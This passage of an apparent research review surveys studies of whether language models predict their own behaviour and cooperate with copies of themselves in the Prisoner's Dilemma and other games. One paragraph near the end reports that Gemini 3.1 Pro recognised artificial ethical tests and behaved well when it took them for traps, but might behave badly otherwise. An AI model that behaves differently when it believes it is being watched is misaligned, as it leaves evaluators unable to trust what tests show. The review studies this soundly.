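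Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its own output by simulating itself. To find the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it could work out "Fuji" internally and then read off the "u". This doesn't lead to a regress, because completing the phrase doesn't require another self-prediction. But the model has to fit the whole simulation into the computation for one token. This may be why the models couldn't beat simple guessing about long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. This seems to fit Lloyd's point that foreseeing a decision takes at least as much work as making it.

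The advantage in self-prediction also disappeared on a more practical question, whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. Training in self-prediction also did not clearly improve the models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves.

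### Self-knowledge or similarity?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that a model may not need to know anything about itself to forecast itself by simulation. The model only has to answer the inner question and inspect the result, and it could do the same when asked about any other model. Its forecasts would then be best for models that resemble it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study that found this pattern, with models having no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what similarity explains. The paper concludes that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because they have privileged access to the concepts they have learned. But it adds that these self-prediction studies don't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

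That kind of access might be enough for an agent to predict its twin. A model that predicts others by answering the question itself should predict an exact copy as well as it predicts itself, even if it doesn't know the other is a copy.

Later tests have tried to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge of how language models behave. One concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model writes a sentence and then judges its own temperature, while other models judge it from the prompt and the sentence. A very odd sentence suggests a high temperature, whichever model wrote it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, models predict their own temperature no better than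 that of other models.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the comparison between self-trained models and outsiders on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions about how a model's behaviour would change if the prompt were different. Training greatly improved their forecasts, but the outsider did as well as the model itself for both models. Both are much smaller than the Llama model that Binder and colleagues used, which might explain the different result, since GPT-3.5 had shown almost no advantage either.

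*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from models of other families that had given the same answers. This was true of every model family tested, including Gemma 3, which doesn't produce a reasoning trace to consult when explaining itself. However, the study didn't compare these with explanations from other models in the same family, so a close relative might have explained the model just as well.

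*Can LLMs Introspect?* also describes an experiment in which models learned to give particular weights to features of the options they chose between. The weights they then reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they actually used, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the paper favours a stricter standard, under which a model has privileged access only if it beats every outside method that needs no more computation. In the tests it examined, a simple statistical formula applied to a numerical encoding of the prompt did as well as the model, so the prompt alone contained enough information to make the forecast.

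*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another review, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. The clearest advantage so far is on short answers that a model could plausibly simulate, but even there the tests don't rule out that a sufficiently similar model would do as well.

### Telling a model that it is playing itself

In a public goods game, players decide how many of their points to put into a common pool, which grows and is then divided equally. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds. Each model received 10 points a round, and the pool was worth 1.6 times what the players put in. A player therefore lost 0.2 points for each point it contributed, and the other player gained 0.8.

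Long and Teplica told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves, using the model's own name. They also told some models to put the common good first and others to maximise their own points. In the first study, no model actually played itself. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, with 100 games for each combination of prompts.

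When both players had selfish instructions, seeing its own name as the opponent's raised GPT-4o's average contribution by 3.0 points and Sonnet's by 3.3, but it lowered them by 2.3 and 0.4 points when both had instructions to favour the common good. The selfish models' increases shrank to about 0.1 and 0.5 points in a second study, which reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer repeated the opponent's name every round. The presentation may have mattered as much as the name, since Sonnet sometimes remarked on the constant reminders in the first study.

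A third study used four real copies of each model, with 50 games per condition. When Sonnet was instructed to favour the common good, its contributions were up to about 2.5 points higher per round if it was told that it was playing itself. GPT-4o showed no significant difference, and Llama gave less when instructed to be selfish. In the study that asked for reasoning, the models rarely discussed what it meant to play themselves, though some mentioned that the players had similar abilities. Being told that they were playing themselves therefore changed how some models played, but there is little sign that they were reasoning about a twin.

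### A twin with a similarity score

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tests that reasoning in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each model was told in its prompt that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, and that each agent was trying to maximise its own points. Nine models gave ten responses at each level from 0 to 100 per cent.

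When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. When it was mentioned, six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. One of its responses at 100 per cent similarity included the argument that both players would see that defecting is dominant, and so both would defect. Exact copies make the same choice, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both defecting is the worse outcome.

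The models that cooperated often calculated expected payoffs, but the right answer depends on what "60 per cent similar" means. Most often, they assumed that the other agent would copy their move with that probability and otherwise defect. Cooperation is then better at any similarity above 50 per cent, including 60. A few responses assumed that the other agent would otherwise do the *opposite*, which gives the evidential threshold of 75 per cent worked out earlier and makes defection better at 60 per cent.

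Arguments about twins in this dilemma are decades old, and the models were probably trained on many of them, so a good argument in a reasoning trace might just be repeated. Changing the payoffs is a better test. If mutual cooperation earns 5 points instead of 2, and cooperating still loses a player 1 point, the threshold falls from 50 to 20 per cent under the more common assumption. In two versions with larger benefits from cooperation, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated once the level reached a point between 10 and 30 per cent. Gemini also switched sharply at about 50 per cent in the original game when it reasoned at length. These models seem to be applying the argument to the numbers they are given.

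Other results look more like habit. When the prompt gave only the order of the outcomes, from best to worst, the models usually filled in the textbook payoffs. When the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only at zero difference, although the information was the same. Gemini and Haiku even responded to a score that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses, which can't show how another agent will play.

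The models were also poor judges of similarity. Given another model's answers and explanations on a hard exam, they rated it as highly similar to themselves even though the two models' answers often differed. When they then played each other, pairs given these ratings averaged 1.62 points, while pairs given scores based on how often their answers agreed averaged 1.02, close to the result of mutual defection. Overestimating similarity can thus produce cooperation, but it would also leave a model open to exploitation by a partner that wasn't like it.

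In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Cuhel separated the effects of identity and similarity across seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This fits the evidential argument for cooperating with a twin, which depends only on the correlation. It also suggests that these models don't simply favour copies of themselves.

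### When copies need to differ

Thinking alike helps two players who need to make the same choice, but it can hurt if they need to make different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both cases with 13 models in about 53,000 runs. They told each model that the other player was the same model, showed it the payoffs and asked it to maximise its own reward. The copies played once, without communicating. The researchers also rotated the labels of the actions, so that two copies couldn't appear to coordinate just because both favoured the first option on the list.

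They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, a score of 0.5 would mean an average of 1.5 points each. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the study's versions of the dilemma. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two strongest models, did better than the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games.

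In games that reward players for choosing different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5. Two copies with the same information tended to make the same choice, and knowing they were copies gave them no way to decide which one should choose differently. They could have randomised, but many did worse than the equilibrium in which both players randomise. Model size didn't predict success. Sinishaw and colleagues ran team games only with the smaller models, and nearly all the scores were below equilibrium once each player had three actions.

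These scores compare the models' play with an equilibrium, not with how the same models play against a stranger, so a model that cooperates with everyone would also score well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most recent models defect in a single round when nobody mentions similarity, which suggests that knowing about the copy contributed to the strong models' cooperation, but measuring that effect would require a control group.

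Meulemans and colleagues study agents that must infer for themselves how similar their partners are to them. They report that language models and other foundation models, when they plan optimally, consistently reach stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They explain this by saying that an agent that considers cooperating takes this as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. In repeated play, the threat of retaliation could also produce cooperation. The agent's final decision is a better test of their explanation, because by then the agent has seen how its partner behaves but faces no future rounds in which the partner could retaliate.

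### Language models as self-predictors

A more ambitious view is that a language model's actions are themselves predictions. The case for it runs roughly like this:

1. A language model predicts text. Once its designers connect the text to tools, some of these predictions change the world.
2. Training favours responses that people like, so a model benefits from modelling its users, including what they expect of it. It therefore needs a model of itself.
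3. A predictor whose output changes the world has to anticipate that output to predict the world accurately. A capable one should learn to do so.

On this view, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to come true because the predictor holds it. "I will pick up the glass" is an action if believing it leads the predictor to pick up the glass. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. Sunrise isn't a goal, because it will happen whatever the predictor does. The account doesn't need a separate utility function.

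Joyce also treated beliefs about one's own decisions as self-fulfilling, and the same problem arises here. If "I will cooperate" and "I will defect" would each come true if believed, a model can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Supporters of the view can say that training gives a model biases, including a sense of its own character, that favour one prediction, but they don't yet have a full mathematical theory of how this works. Long-term goals are another difficulty, since a young athlete may train for an Olympic medal she doesn't expect to win.

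In some ethical tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the scenario was artificial. It tended to behave well if it took the scenario for a trap, but it might behave badly if it took it for a puzzle or a simulation. We would expect this from a predictor that continues the most coherent story, but an agent with a fixed desire to do what the testers wanted might behave the same way. The result therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

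Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour and found that its forecasts of that behaviour changed to match. The self-prediction view also requires changes in the forecasts to change the behaviour. To test this, researchers could train a model on false forecasts of its own answers, without showing it any of the answers themselves, and see whether its behaviour shifted towards the forecasts. A control group would be trained on the same forecasts about a different model, to check whether models simply imitate what they have read. The forecasts should concern arbitrary choices, because general knowledge of language models is little help in predicting those. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) already uses arbitrary preferences to separate self-modelling from the simulation of text in general.

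A similar experiment could test how models reason about their copies. Researchers could retrain one of two copies to behave differently, without changing its name, and show the other copy some of its choices before a final round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that uses its own deliberation as evidence about its partner should now cooperate less, while one that has only learned that copies cooperate should cooperate as much as before.
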